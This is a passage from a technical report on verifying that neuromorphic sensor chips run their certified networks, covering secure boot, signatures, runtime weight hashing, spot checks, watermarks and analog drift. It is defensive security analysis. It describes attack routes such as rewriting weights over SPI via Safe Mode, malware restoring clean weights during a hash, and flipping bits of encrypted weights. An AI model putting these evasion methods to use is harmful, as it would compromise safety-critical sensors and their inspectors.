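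### Reading the network back

After loading, the host can either assume that the chip holds what it sent or read the memory back and compare. Reading back would catch a transmission error, a faulty memory cell, or a circuit on the connection that alters only incoming data. It would not catch a compromised loader, which can falsely report success, or a circuit that also falsifies the data read back.

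Transferring 3.2 MB takes only about 0.4 seconds in each direction, assuming one bit per cycle and a clock period of 15 nanoseconds, the shortest that the AKD1500 data sheet allows on the host's SPI connection. The data sheet gives commands for reading addresses on the chip but does not explain how to read the weight memory, so a designer should ask BrainChip before relying on read-back. If a chip does not allow read-back, the loader can run a few stored test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. That would reveal a failed load but could easily miss a small, targeted change.

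The AKD1500 data sheet also shows why a correctly loaded network may not stay correct. The SPI interface accepts commands as soon as the chip leaves reset, with no set-up. The chip normally turns off the clocks of the interface that its host doesn't use, but an input pin can select Safe Mode, a clock setting unrelated to security that keeps both interfaces active. On a sensor whose host uses PCIe, someone who can reach the pins might use Safe Mode to rewrite the network over SPI after the host finishes its checks.

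### Signatures that last ten years

An offline sensor accepts any configuration that its stored public key verifies, even if an attacker has stolen the matching private key, because nobody can revoke the key remotely. Expiry dates help little without a trustworthy clock. The sensor should therefore have a second, unused root key from the start, so that an inspector can retire the first one during a visit.

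Google's profile recommends Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 64-byte signatures. Its main weakness over ten years is that a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. The profile also notes that some implementations may be vulnerable to injected errors, which matters when an attacker can reach a device that signs its own evidence. It also accepts ECDSA, an older scheme with the same weakness to quantum computers.

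For designers who want protection against quantum attack, the profile specifies two strengths of ML-DSA, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87. It notes that CNSA 2.0, the US requirements for national security systems, accepts only ML-DSA-87. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes and its public key 2,592. Both are negligible beside a 3.2 MB network, but the key is too big for many fuse banks, which can hold its hash instead. Hash-based signatures are a more cautious option because their security rests only on a hash function. Some require the signer never to reuse a one-time key. A laboratory that signs a few configurations a year could keep track of which keys it has used, but a mistake would let others forge signatures.

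The boot ROM's key needs the most caution, because no update can replace the code that uses it. Requiring both an Ed25519 and a post-quantum signature at every signature check is safest, because a forger would have to break both schemes. The device's own answers are less critical, because the inspector checks them within minutes.

### How storage affects the boot check

If the weight memory is volatile, the chip reloads the certified weights at every restart. This erases any changes an attacker made to the SRAM, along with the evidence of them, but it also erases everything the chip has learned. A sensor that takes all summer to adapt to the viaduct it monitors would have to start again if its battery died.

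To keep what it has learned, the sensor has to save its weights to flash and reload them at start-up, and the saved weights won't match any hash on the certificate. The loader can require a MAC made with a key that only this device can derive. This proves that the device saved the file, but not that it learned the weights properly. The file also needs protection against rollback. The viaduct nodes in the *EdgeSpike* preprint save their weights about 31,500 times a year, too often to burn a fuse for each save. A rewritable counter, kept in protected memory and incremented once a day, would need 3,650 steps in ten years and would limit an attacker to restoring weights from the same day.

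Non-volatile analog weights are harder to verify at power-on. *Improving Dependability of Neuromorphic Computing With Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) describes chips whose memory cells keep their values without power, so the chip does not reload them at start-up. If the device still has the file used to program the cells, a boot check can verify that file, but the check will pass even if the cells now hold a different network. Establishing what the cells contain requires measuring them.

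### Locking weights with a resistive-memory array

*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that does tie analog weights to the start-up process, though for a different purpose. A single grid of resistive memory cells both runs a network and generates the key that unlocks it.

To make the key, the device applies a voltage pulse that has an even chance of switching each cell to low resistance. Small manufacturing differences influence which cells switch. The device then applies a set of read voltages, called the challenge, and turns the resulting currents into bits. The cells form a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on variations that nobody can reproduce in another copy. The model's owner encrypts the weights with the key and sends them with the challenge.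 At start-up, the device applies the challenge to regenerate the key, decrypts the weights, and writes them over the pattern that produced the key.

Singh and colleagues report responses that were 100% repeatable and a uniqueness score of 47.78%. A score of 50% would mean two arrays agree no more often than chance. They demonstrated the network's arithmetic on a 16-by-16 array but report no test of the full locking procedure. They also don't explain how the array returns to the same pattern at the next start, after the weights have replaced it. Switching varies from one cycle to the next as well as between cells, so repeating the pulse may not restore the pattern.

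The design is meant to keep the network secret, so that a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it on another device. Attestation needs integrity, which encryption alone does not provide. Singh and colleagues describe no MAC or signature and do not name a cipher. If the cipher combines the data with a key stream bit by bit, as many do, flipping one bit of the file flips the same bit of the weight. An attacker who knows where a weight is stored could turn a 50 into −78 by flipping its top bit, without learning the key. The device would decrypt the altered file and load it as usual. If the device checked a signature over the weights, it would detect the change whether or not they were encrypted. The same applies to encrypted network loading in the European NEUROPULS project, which the next section discusses.

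### Secure boot in neuromorphic products

The AKD1500 data sheet describes how to load a network but lists no chapter on secure boot or signature checks, which leaves both to the host. BrainChip offers the chip for use with any processor that has a PCIe or SPI connection, so a designer can choose a host with documented secure boot. Microchip's *Security Features*, for example, lists signature checks on code, certificate revocation, and boot flash that the designer can make unchangeable.

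The older AKD1000 could run the configuration loader itself. Arm's *AKD1000* page lists a built-in Cortex-M4 processor, and BrainChip's *AKD1000 Akida System-on-Chip Product Brief* (2025) lists an SPI memory interface for booting and configuration. The vendor would need to confirm whether the first code the chip runs can check a signature.

Innatera's *Pulsar* product page describes a spiking engine and a RISC-V microcontroller on the same chip and does not mention secure boot. This is only weak evidence that the chip lacks it, because a marketing page could easily omit it. Having both parts on one chip would at least remove the exposed connection between host and neural cores. *CoVE* (2023), a design for much larger RISC-V systems, has a hardware root of trust that verifies the configuration of the chip's other hardware modules, which could include a neuromorphic engine.

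### After start-up

Even a complete chain of checks covers only the seconds before the network starts running. If a sensor restarts once a year, there is plenty of time between checks for malware to exploit a flaw in correctly signed firmware, for a worn memory cell to flip, or for someone to connect to the SPI pins. Permitted learning also changes the weights from the first learning epoch onward. Kiri and colleagues assume a sound secure boot beneath their own system and exclude fault injection and invasive hardware changes from their threat model, although an unattended sensor is vulnerable to both. To detect changes after startup, the device has to measure the chip again while it is running.

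## Hashing digital weights and learning settings in the field

Researchers have hashed the memory of running embedded devices with ordinary processors and timed the measurements. A limited search found no such work on neuromorphic chips, so the claims below about plasticity and neural cores are extrapolated from how the chips work. They apply only to digital weights, because analog readings vary too much to hash.

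### A full measurement, step by step

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, define the record that a device produces at time $t$ as

$$M_t = \bigl\langle\, t,\; H(\text{mem}_t),\; \mathrm{MAC}_K\bigl(t, H(\text{mem}_t)\bigr) \bigr\rangle$$

where $\text{mem}_t$ is the content of memory at that time, $H$ is a hash function and $K$ is a secret key that only the measuring code can read. They designed the record for devices that measure themselves on a schedule, but it suits an inspector's visit too. On a chip that learns, the root of trust could produce it in seven steps:

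1. Copy the learning settings, including the on/off switches, into protected memory.
2. Stop new input, wait for the current learning epoch to end, and turn plasticity off.
3. Block every other route by which software or hardware could write to the neural cores.
4. Read each core's memory over a connection that no other code can use.
5. Hash the data in the certificate's canonical order, with a separate hash for each group of items.
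6. Compute a MAC or signature over the hashes, the time and, if an inspector is present, the nonce.
7. Restore the learning switches, allow writing again and restart the input.

The root of trust reads the settings first because the measurement turns plasticity off, which changes one of them. The sample certificate lists learning between the hidden and output neurons as on, so a sound device would fail the check if the root of trust read the switches after turning plasticity off.

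### How each step can fail

If plasticity stays on, the weights can change during the hash. Suppose a learning epoch ends when the hash has covered the first 60 of 128 cores. The hash then combines old weights from those 60 cores with new weights from the other 68. The chip never held that combination of weights, and no reference value can match it.

An attacker can exploit the same gap on purpose. Malware that has edited core 100 can put the certified weights back just before the hash reaches that core, then restore the edit afterwards. Carpent and colleagues prevent this on their microcontroller by keeping the measuring code in read-only memory and having the processor ignore all interrupts until the code finishes. That isn't enough on a neuromorphic chip, because the neural cores can keep changing weights while the processor runs the measurement. An attacker could also use a direct memory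 access (DMA) controller, which moves data without involving the processor. Kiri and colleagues assume a DMA controller that enforces access permissions, and a neuromorphic device would need similar control over its learning hardware.

The simplest way to get a consistent snapshot is to stop the network for the whole measurement, but the sensor then misses whatever happens. The sample certificate allows only 512 weights to learn, occupying half a kilobyte. The root of trust could copy those while the network is stopped, restart the network with learning still off, and hash the fixed weights while the sensor works, provided that nothing can write to the fixed weights.

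Compromised software on the host processor can defeat the reading step by supplying a stored copy of the certified weights, which gives the right hash and a genuine MAC. The root of trust must therefore operate the connection to the chip directly. TrustZone-M, Arm's system for dividing a microcontroller into a secure and a normal part, can reserve peripherals as well as memory for the secure part. A designer could reserve the SPI controller, but ordinary software would then have to send every input for the chip through the secure part. An attacker could still add a circuit to the connection that falsifies what the host reads, and only a root of trust inside the neuromorphic chip would rule this out.

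Errors in the canonical order mostly cause false alarms, because a correct network encoded in the wrong order produces the wrong hash. A false map of the network's placement is more serious, because it could direct the measuring code to a clean copy in unused memory. The signing step fails if someone extracts the key, or if malware can set the clock that supplies $t$. The last step fails if the device loses power while learning is off. A device that restarts in that state would stop adapting without any sign of a fault, so the start-up code should always set the switches from the certificate.

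### What a full hash costs

Carpent and colleagues timed the measurement on two processors and found that the time grows in proportion to memory size on both. An 8 MHz microcontroller took about 7 seconds for 10 KB, and a 1 GHz processor took 285.6 milliseconds for 10 MB. Scaling these figures linearly gives the times below. The first Loihi has 33 MB of memory, and 1 KB is a generous allowance for learning settings like those in the sample certificate.

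| Memory to hash | 8 MHz microcontroller | 1 GHz processor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning settings, 1 KB | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| AKD1500 weights, 3.2 MB | 37 minutes | 91 milliseconds |
| First Loihi, 33 MB | 6.4 hours | 0.94 seconds |

The 6.4-hour figure is a rough guide at best, because it is extrapolated from a measurement of 10 KB by a factor of 3,300. Clock speed is also a poor predictor. The faster processor took roughly 24,500 times less time per byte than the microcontroller, but its clock was only 125 times faster. The rest of the difference comes from the clock cycles spent on each byte, about 5,600 on the microcontroller and about 29 on the faster processor.

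Results from a more recent board suggest that small processors can be faster. Kiri and colleagues used a 110 MHz microcontroller that takes 77 milliseconds to check a 76 KB model and its code against a stored hash and to decrypt half of the model. At that rate, 3.2 MB would take a little over three seconds. Designers should time the hash on the processor they plan to use.

On a fast host, reading the memory may take longer than hashing it. The AKD1500 needs about 0.4 seconds to transfer 3.2 MB over SPI, four times as long as the 1 GHz processor takes to hash it. On a slow host, battery capacity limits how often the memory can be hashed. Assuming the 8 MHz microcontroller draws 5 milliwatts, hashing 33 MB would use 32 milliwatt-hours, and fewer than 20 such measurements would drain a 200 mAh coin cell.

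The protective hardware adds little overhead by comparison. Carpent and colleagues added 13% more registers and 14% more look-up tables to the microcontroller's design, and their measuring code took up 4.9 KB with HMAC-SHA256, a common MAC. A public-key signature adds a fixed 230 milliseconds to each measurement on the 110 MHz board.

### Hash trees

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, keeps intermediate hashes that show where in memory a change occurred. On Loihi 2, the root of trust would hash the memory of each of the 128 cores separately, join the hashes in pairs, and hash each pair to get 64 new hashes. It would repeat this until a single hash, the root, remained. The signature needs to cover only the root.

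Suppose core 77, counting from 0, has changed. The root doesn't match, so the verifier requests the two hashes below it. Only the hash for cores 64 to 127 differs from its reference value, so the verifier requests the two hashes below that one and finds the mismatch in cores 64 to 95. After seven steps in all, the verifier reaches core 77, and the device has sent only stored hashes. The whole tree takes 8 KB.

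For 128 cores, a plain 4 KB list of hashes would work almost as well as a tree. The tree becomes more useful as the pieces get smaller. If the root of trust divides 33 MB into blocks of 4 KB, the list grows to about 8,000 hashes, or 258 KB, but the tree still leads to the changed block in 13 steps. The device should put different marker bytes in front of blocks and pairs before hashing them, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as the contents of a block.

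Trees also make permitted changes faster to record. If learning changes only one core, the root of trust rehashes that core and recomputes the seven hashes above it. For a 33 MB chip with 128 equal-sized cores, this means rehashing about 258 KB, which takes three minutes on the 8 MHz microcontroller instead of the 6.4 hours needed for the whole chip. The hashes for the other 127 cores must still match the certificate exactly.

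Reusing stored hashes is safe only if the root of trust can identify every core that could have changed. If it reuses a core's hash because no software has written to that core, it will miss a failed memory cell there or an edit somebody made through the chip's pins. An inspector should therefore require a complete new reading at every visit.

### Why spot checks miss small edits

A device that can't afford a full hash might read a random sample of its weights instead. If it reads a fraction $f$ of them and an attacker has altered $n$, the chance of missing every altered weight is approximately

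$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1-f)^n$$

Reading a random 1% of the weights misses all 20 altered weights with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. To bring that below 5% in one check, the device would have to read 14% of its weights. Repeating the check also helps if the edit stays in place and each sample is new and unpredictable. After 15 checks of 1% each, the chance of having missed all 20 is just under 5%. If only one weight is altered, getting below 5% takes 299 checks.

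Edits this small can ruin a network if the attacker chooses them well. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, cut the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa from 94% to 50% by flipping three bits. In GPT-2 Medium, one flipped bit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 38 to about $7 \times 10^{44}$. Spiking networks may be less fragile, but a certifier has no reason to assume so.

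Several groups have looked for checks that take less work than a full hash and catch more changes than a random sample. All but one of the methods below come from work on conventional neural networks, and the exception is a design with no published attestation results.

### Checksums for flipped bits

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, exploit a regularity in how attackers choose bits. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128, which does the most damage. In 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, 913 of the 1,000 flips hit a top bit. The method adds up the weights in a group and keeps two bits of the sum $M$:

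$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

If a group's weights add up to 1,000, then $S_A = 1$ and $S_B = 1$. If an attacker flips the top bit of a 5, it becomes −123 and the sum drops to 872. This changes $S_B$ to 0, which reveals the attack. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which $S_A$ detects. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out in a plain sum, so the method uses a secret key to give each weight a plus or minus sign before adding, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

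On ResNet-18, the method caught an average of 9.6 flips out of 10. It added less than 1% to the running time in simulation, and the stored bits took up 5.6 KB. When it finds a mismatch, it sets the whole group to zero, which restored accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on the group size. On an attested device, that repair would itself depart from the certificate, so the device would have to report it.

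A match is good evidence only that nobody has flipped a few top bits. If the attacker changes a 50 into a 40, the sum falls from 1,000 to 990 and both signature bits stay the same. A change of 10 escapes detection about 92% of the time, because $S_B$ changes only when the sum crosses a multiple of 128. Li and colleagues also assume that attackers can alter only DRAM, the separate main memory, and not on-chip SRAM, where Akida keeps its weights.

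### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the owner trains into the weights, so that someone with the right key can recognize the network later. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepAttest*, use one to stop customers from running unauthorized models on a vendor's hardware. Their method averages the weights of a chosen layer over its outputs to get a list of numbers $w$, and multiplies this by a secret matrix $X$. It then fine-tunes the network to reduce

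$$L = L_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}(f - Xw)$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary training error, $f$ is a fingerprint unique to the device, MSE is the mean squared error and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training favours the fingerprint. On the device, a trusted execution environment, a protected area that ordinary software cannot alter, reads the layer and blocks the network unless every bit of the fingerprint's code is correct.

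With one check per 100 images, the method slowed an Intel processor by 7.2% and a simulated graphics processor by 4.4%. The marked layers held only 10% to 13% of each model, and Alsharkawy and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter the rest without affecting the fingerprint. Some edits inside a marked layer also go undetected. For example, raising one weight by 10 and lowering another from the same input by 10 leaves the average, and therefore the fingerprint, unchanged.

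Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, extend the idea to large language models and put a watermark in every layer. The trusted execution environment keeps a stored input for each layer, runs a few randomly chosen layers on it, and looks for the watermark in their outputs. This slowed the models by 8% to 9% on average. If the attacker has altered $t$ of $N$ layers and each of $r$ rounds checks $k$ layers, the chance of escaping detection is

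$$P_{\text{evasion}} = \left(\frac{\binom{N-t}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{r}$$

If an attacker alters 4 of 36 layers and 4 are checked per round, the attacker escapes detection in one round 61% of the time and in all ten rounds 0.7% of the time. By the same formula, an attacker who alters a single layer escapes detection in all ten rounds 31% of the time.

The formula also assumes that an altered layer always loses its watermark. Tests by Zhang and colleagues support this for layers retrained on other data, but did not include edits of a few bits. The method also depends on a trustworthy operating system, which is risky on an unattended sensor. Finally, a watermark is evidence that the network descends from the vendor's model, but an inspector needs to know that it matches the certified version bit for bit.

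### Testing the output instead of the weights

TrustSeed checks what the network computes. The verifier sends a random input and a secret seed. Inside its trusted execution environment, the device uses the seed to select several hundred weights and temporarily change them. The device runs the altered network once, hashes the activity of the last hidden layer together with the output, and returns the signed hash. The verifier does the same with its own clean copy and compares the hashes. The temporary changes prevent an attacker from preparing answers with a clean model.

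Alsharkawy and colleagues found that this method was up to 127 times faster than hashing the whole model on a desktop graphics card, and 7 to 30 times faster on two small Nvidia boards. It caught every deliberate attack they tried, including the single bit flip that wrecked GPT-2 Medium. However, when they flipped the top bit of one random weight, the method detected the change only about 70% of the time, rising to 100% at seven flips. The abstract's claim of reliably detecting single-bit alterations is therefore true of the damaging flips they selected but not of flips in general.

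The method would probably be less sensitive on a spiking network that reports only spikes. The leaky neuron with a threshold of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.9 first fires on the third step for any input weight between about 0.37 and 0.52, so an attacker could change its weight from 0.40 to 0.50 without changing when it first fires. Weights from a neuron that stays silent during the test have no effect on the output. Hashing the membrane potentials as well would help detect the change from 0.40 to 0.50, but not changes to the weights from a silent neuron.

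An offline sensor could run the test when an inspector brings a seed. Between visits, it would have to generate its own seeds and store the results, which the verifier could later check against an exact simulation of the chip. Plasticity has to be off throughout the test, and the device must reload its weights if the power fails before it has undone the temporary changes.

### A timed random walk through memory

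The one proposal aimed at neuromorphic hardware comes from a European project developing an accelerator that computes with light. In *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project*, Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues (2023) want to attest the device using a physical unclonable function (PUF) made of optical components in the accelerator, instead of a separate security chip.

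The verifier sends the time and a challenge, which the PUF turns into a response $r_1$. The time and the response together seed a random number generator that determines the order in which the device visits its memory. Each block $m_i$ then goes into a chain of hashes:

$$h_1 = H(m_1, r_1), \qquad h_{i+1} = H(m_{i+1},\, r_{i+1},\, h_i)$$

The PUF produces each new response from the previous one. The verifier, which has a copy of the correct memory and a software model of the PUF, computes the same chain. It accepts the device only if the final hash is right and arrives in time.

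The time limit replaces the protected measuring code. A compromised device could keep a clean copy of whatever it has altered and read from that copy during the hash, but it can't predict the order in which addresses will be read, so it has to check each one, which takes time. If these checks slowed a 91-millisecond hash by 1%, the verifier would have to detect a delay of less than a millisecond. As Carpent and colleagues point out, timing methods need the verifier to be close enough that the round-trip time is negligible or constant. An inspector connected by cable meets this requirement, but nobody can time the device between visits.

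Pavanello and colleagues expect the PUF to deliver at least 5 gigabits per second, fast enough not to delay the hash, but they report no attestation measurements. The design also assumes a perfectly reliable PUF, because one wrong bit in a response would corrupt every later hash. If the design works, the hash covers all the memory it reads, including any weights stored there, but it cannot verify the optical components' settings. A separate function loads the network in encrypted form, which leaves the same integrity gap as the encrypted resistive-memory design.

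### Proving where a result came from

All of these methods check the model only at certain moments, so they don't show which model produced a given result. VECODI, the microcontroller system that Kiri and colleagues built, links each result to the model that produced it. The secure part of the processor checks the hash of the code and the model once, when it sets up a protected area for them, and then locks that area against all other software. To run the network, it turns off interrupts and unlocks the area until the run is complete. It then signs a statement that covers the code, the model's identifier, a run counter, the settings passed to the program and the output.

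The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a 1.16-second run, plus 230 milliseconds for the signature. Users had to trust 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 if the whole network ran in the secure part. The device blocked the researchers' attempts to read the locked model, write to the code and replay an old request.

On the viaduct, such a proof would link an alarm, or a day without one, to the certified network. But each run needs a request signed by an authorized user, so an unattended sensor would have to carry a supply of signed requests or use a modified scheme. Kiri and colleagues also ran the network on the microcontroller itself, and locking the microcontroller's memory doesn't protect weights stored in separate neural cores. Learning would cause another problem. If the program changed its own weights during a run, the signed statement would still carry the identifier of the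 model as installed.

### None of these methods covers the learning rule

These methods were designed to protect networks whose weights stay fixed after deployment, not to certify a learning rule. Reversing the signs in Loihi's timing rule would not change RADAR's checksums or either kind of watermark, because they depend only on the weights. It would not change TrustSeed's result either, because the test runs with plasticity off. VECODI and the NEUROPULS walk would detect the edit only if the learning settings were in the code or memory that they hash.

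The certificate lists the learning rule, so a full hash covers it. The learning settings are also small enough for the device to check far more often than the weights. Even the 8 MHz microcontroller needs less than a second to hash 1 KB, so a sensor that can hash its weights only once a month could hash its learning settings every hour.

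## Checking analog weights, whose readings drift and vary

Analog readings vary and drift, so the verifier has to accept some difference from the reference value, and an attacker can make any change within that tolerance undetected. Several groups have recently measured how far analog cells move, mostly on small test arrays meant for conventional neural networks. A limited search found no published scheme for attesting analog weights on a neuromorphic chip, so the calculations below that apply these measurements to attestation are original and untested.

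### Programming error, drift and read noise

A chip cannot set a cell's conductance exactly. It applies a small voltage pulse, reads the cell, and repeats until the reading is close enough to the target. The remaining difference is the programming error. In *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 cells of resistive memory, a type of memristor. Getting within 2% of the target took an average of 11 pulses per cell, and getting within 0.2% took 89. At the 0.2% tolerance, the standard deviation was below 0.1 microsiemens (µS) on a conductance scale of roughly 10 to 90 µS.

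Ten minutes later the standard deviation had grown to 0.6 µS, and after an hour the cells' conductance had fallen by an average of 0.7 µS. This gradual change, called drift, has an average part that a verifier can predict and a random part that differs from cell to cell.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA+*, use a formula for this drift that a verifier should not copy as printed. They give the average change after $t$ seconds as $0.089 \cdot \log(t)$ µS, with a plus sign and no base for the logarithm, and attribute the model to IBM's simulation toolkit. The code in IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.inference.noise.reram* uses the natural logarithm and a minus sign:

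$$\mu(t) = -0.089 \ln t, \qquad s(t) = 0.042 \ln t + 0.412$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change and $s$ is its standard deviation, both in µS. The measurements support the code, because its natural logarithm gives a loss of 0.73 µS after an hour, close to the 0.7 µS that Falcone and colleagues observed, while a base-10 logarithm would give 0.32 µS. After a year, the code's formula gives an average loss of 1.54 µS with a standard deviation of 1.14 µS. A verifier that used the plus sign would expect the average cell to read about 3.1 µS higher than it does, and would probably reject a sound chip. Even with the correct formula, the one-year figures are extrapolations, because Falcone and colleagues followed the cells for only a week.

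Phase-change memory drifts differently. Its cells contain a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous, and the chip sets a weight by melting part of it. The conductance then falls as

$$G(t) = G_0 \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where $G_0$ is the conductance at time $t_0$ after programming and $\nu$ is the drift coefficient. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, added a thin carbon layer that carries the reading current past the amorphous material. In one version of their cell, the median drift coefficient was 0.006. If $t_0$ is one second, a year is $3.15 \times 10^7$ times as long, and $(3.15 \times 10^7)^{-0.006}$ is 0.90. The cell loses about 10% of its own value.

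By the same formula, the cell loses 6.6% on the first day and only another 3.5% over the rest of the year. A certifier should therefore wait at least a day after programming before taking the reference readings.

A verifier can multiply all the readings by a common factor to cancel the average loss, but cells drift at different rates. After a year, a cell with a drift coefficient of 0.004 keeps 93% of its value and one with 0.008 keeps 87%. Correcting for the median cell leaves the first reading 3.5% too high and the second 3.4% too low. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) reports the same difficulty on a complete IBM chip, whose results were about as precise as those of a digital chip with 3- or 4-bit weights. Syed and colleagues reached more than 5 bits with their main design, but the coefficient of 0.006 comes from a variant with a smaller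 electrical contact, so these results don't show that one device can achieve both figures.

Floating-gate cells, which store a weight as charge trapped on an isolated part of a transistor, move in the opposite direction. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, programmed such cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamperes, stored them at room temperature, and read them after 10, 30 and 60 days. As charge leaked away, the currents rose. The researchers describe a cell's later current $I$ by

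$$\log_{10} I = m \log_{10} I_P + q + \chi$$

where $I_P$ is the current just after programming, $m$ and $q$ describe the average change, and $\chi$ is a random error that differs from cell to cell. A verifier can estimate $m$ and $q$ by fitting a line through all the readings. However, the fit would also absorb a malicious change that resembles drift, such as an increase of 20% in every weight, so the certificate should state the range of $m$ and $q$ that is plausible for the device's age.

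In addition to drift, each cell has read noise, which is random variation between successive readings. In the resistive cells, it was between 0.2% and 2% of the target value. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, measured phase-change cells and found mainly 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. A slow fluctuation shifts a series of quick readings in the same direction, so averaging them reduces the noise less than it would if the readings varied independently.

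### Temperature and the reading circuit

On a viaduct, temperature could change the readings more than a year of drift would. The conductance of an amorphous phase-change cell rises with temperature as $e^{-E_a/kT}$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E_a$ is an activation energy that depends on the material. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for the phase-change material alone and about 0.10 electronvolts for their cells with the carbon layer.

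Warming a cell from −10 °C in winter to 30 °C in summer raises its conductance by 79% in the better cells, which have an activation energy of 0.10 electronvolts, and more than fivefold in the plain material, at 0.29 electronvolts. Around 20 °C, a thermometer error of one degree shifts the result by 1.4% in the better cells and 4% in the plain material. Anyone who can falsify the temperature reading can therefore hide a general change in the weights or make a sound chip fail. It would be safer to include some reference cells with known values on the same array, read them at the same time, and use them to correct the rest.

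The temperature between visits also matters. According to *Cryogenic In-Memory Computing with Phase-Change Memory* (2025), which covers 5 to 400 kelvin, the drift coefficient depends on temperature. A chip that spent a summer inside a hot metal box may therefore not match a drift curve measured in a laboratory.

The reading circuit also adds errors. Chips normally read a whole column at once because the network uses the sum of the currents. Resistance in the wires reduces the voltage that reaches each cell, by an amount that depends on which other cells are active. In simulations by Luquin and colleagues, with columns of 512 cells, circuit effects alone caused an error of 2.5%, and read noise contributed about as much as the voltage loss. But voltage loss repeats exactly when the inputs and weights are the same, so the inspector should read the cells in the same order and with the same inputs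 and timing as the certifier did, preferably one cell at a time.

### Why an ordinary hash fails

A hash of the raw readings would practically never match. The device could instead round each reading to the nearest of a few fixed levels and hash the levels. This works only if every cell stays within its level. If each of $N$ cells independently crosses a rounding boundary with probability $p$, the chance that the hash still matches is

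$$P_{\text{match}} = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

For a million cells and a $p$ of one in a million, that is 37%, so an untouched chip would fail nearly two inspections in three.

Real cells can have error rates far above one in a million. Falcone and colleagues programmed their cells to 35 levels, which were cleanly separated at first, but ten minutes later neighboring levels overlapped by an average of 9.6%. If that figure is the area shared by two neighboring bell curves, and the rounding boundaries lie halfway between levels, about one cell in ten would round to the wrong level. A hash of only 100 cells would then match about once in 24,000 attempts. Reading again doesn't help much, since a cell that has drifted across a boundary usually stays there.

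### Coarse levels with guard bands

A certifier can use fewer levels and leave a wide gap, called a guard band, between them. For the resistive cells, programming error, read noise and a year of random drift together give a standard deviation of about 1.17 µS. IBM's *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model* puts the usable range at 8 to 90 µS. The table assumes evenly spaced levels, normally distributed errors, and a verifier that has already corrected for the average drift.

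| Number of levels | Chance that a cell rounds wrongly after a year | Chance that a hash of a million cells matches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 in 100 | practically zero |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | practically zero |
| 8 | 6 in 10 million | 56% |
| 7 | 5 in a billion | over 99% |

On these assumptions, a hash would work with seven levels per cell, but seven levels carry less than 3 bits. The result also depends on extremely rare errors, because a single defective cell would make the hash fail, and measurements on 32 cells can't show what happens to one cell in a billion.

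Even a reliable match would prove less than it does on a digital chip, because the hash covers the rounded levels but the network computes with the actual conductances. With seven levels, the rounding boundaries are almost 7 µS from each target, so an attacker could raise 1,000 cells by 2 µS each and the hash would still match about 98% of the time.

### Correcting errors with stored helper data

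Another way to get a stable hash is to correct the readings before hashing them. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, developed the theory for fingerprints and other secrets that nobody can read identically twice. When the owner first registers a secret, the system stores helper data called a secure sketch. Later, the system can recover the exact original from the helper data and a new reading, provided that the new reading differs from the original in no more than a set number of places. A fuzzy extractor then turns the recovered original into a cryptographic key.

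Suppose the original reading is the five bits 10110. The system randomly picks one of two codewords, 00000 or 11111. If it picks 11111, it stores the bitwise difference (XOR) between the reading and the codeword, 01001, as helper data. A year later the chip reads 10010, with the third bit wrong. The system XORs this reading with the helper data to get 11011, and the nearest codeword is 11111. It then XORs that codeword with the helper data to recover the original reading, 10110.

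Better codes need much less storage. One construction that Dodis and colleagues describe corrects $t$ errors in $n$ bits with about $t \log_2(n+1)$ bits of helper data. A million resistive cells with 16 levels each hold 4 million bits, and after a year up to 20,000 of the cells would round to a neighboring level. A Gray code numbers the levels so that neighbors differ in only one bit, which means each of these errors flips only one bit. Correcting 20,500 errors would take about 56 KB of helper data for 500 KB of weights. Decoding that many errors at once would be slow on a small processor, so a designer would probably divide the cells into blocks.

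This makes it possible to hash 16 levels instead of seven, but the correction also removes evidence of tampering. In the example, the code can correct at least 500 more errors than drift is likely to cause, so an attacker can alter several hundred cells without changing the hash. Each alteration can be large, because the standard Gray code represents the lowest of 16 levels as 0000 and the highest as 1000, so moving a weight from one end of its range to the other counts as a single error. In the *TrustSeed* experiments, three well-chosen bit flips ruined a language model.

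The theory is meant for recovering the same key from a noisy secret, but in attestation the verifier also needs to know what the noise was. The device should therefore report every correction it made, including how far each reading was from the certified level, and the verifier should judge those differences statistically.

Dodis and colleagues also do not analyze active attacks on the helper data. Such attacks can be serious for a key but matter less for attestation, as long as the signed certificate contains the hash of the original weights. An attacker who replaces the helper data can make the device recover different weights, but their hash will not match the one in the certificate. Signing the helper data as well would prevent the false alarms this causes.

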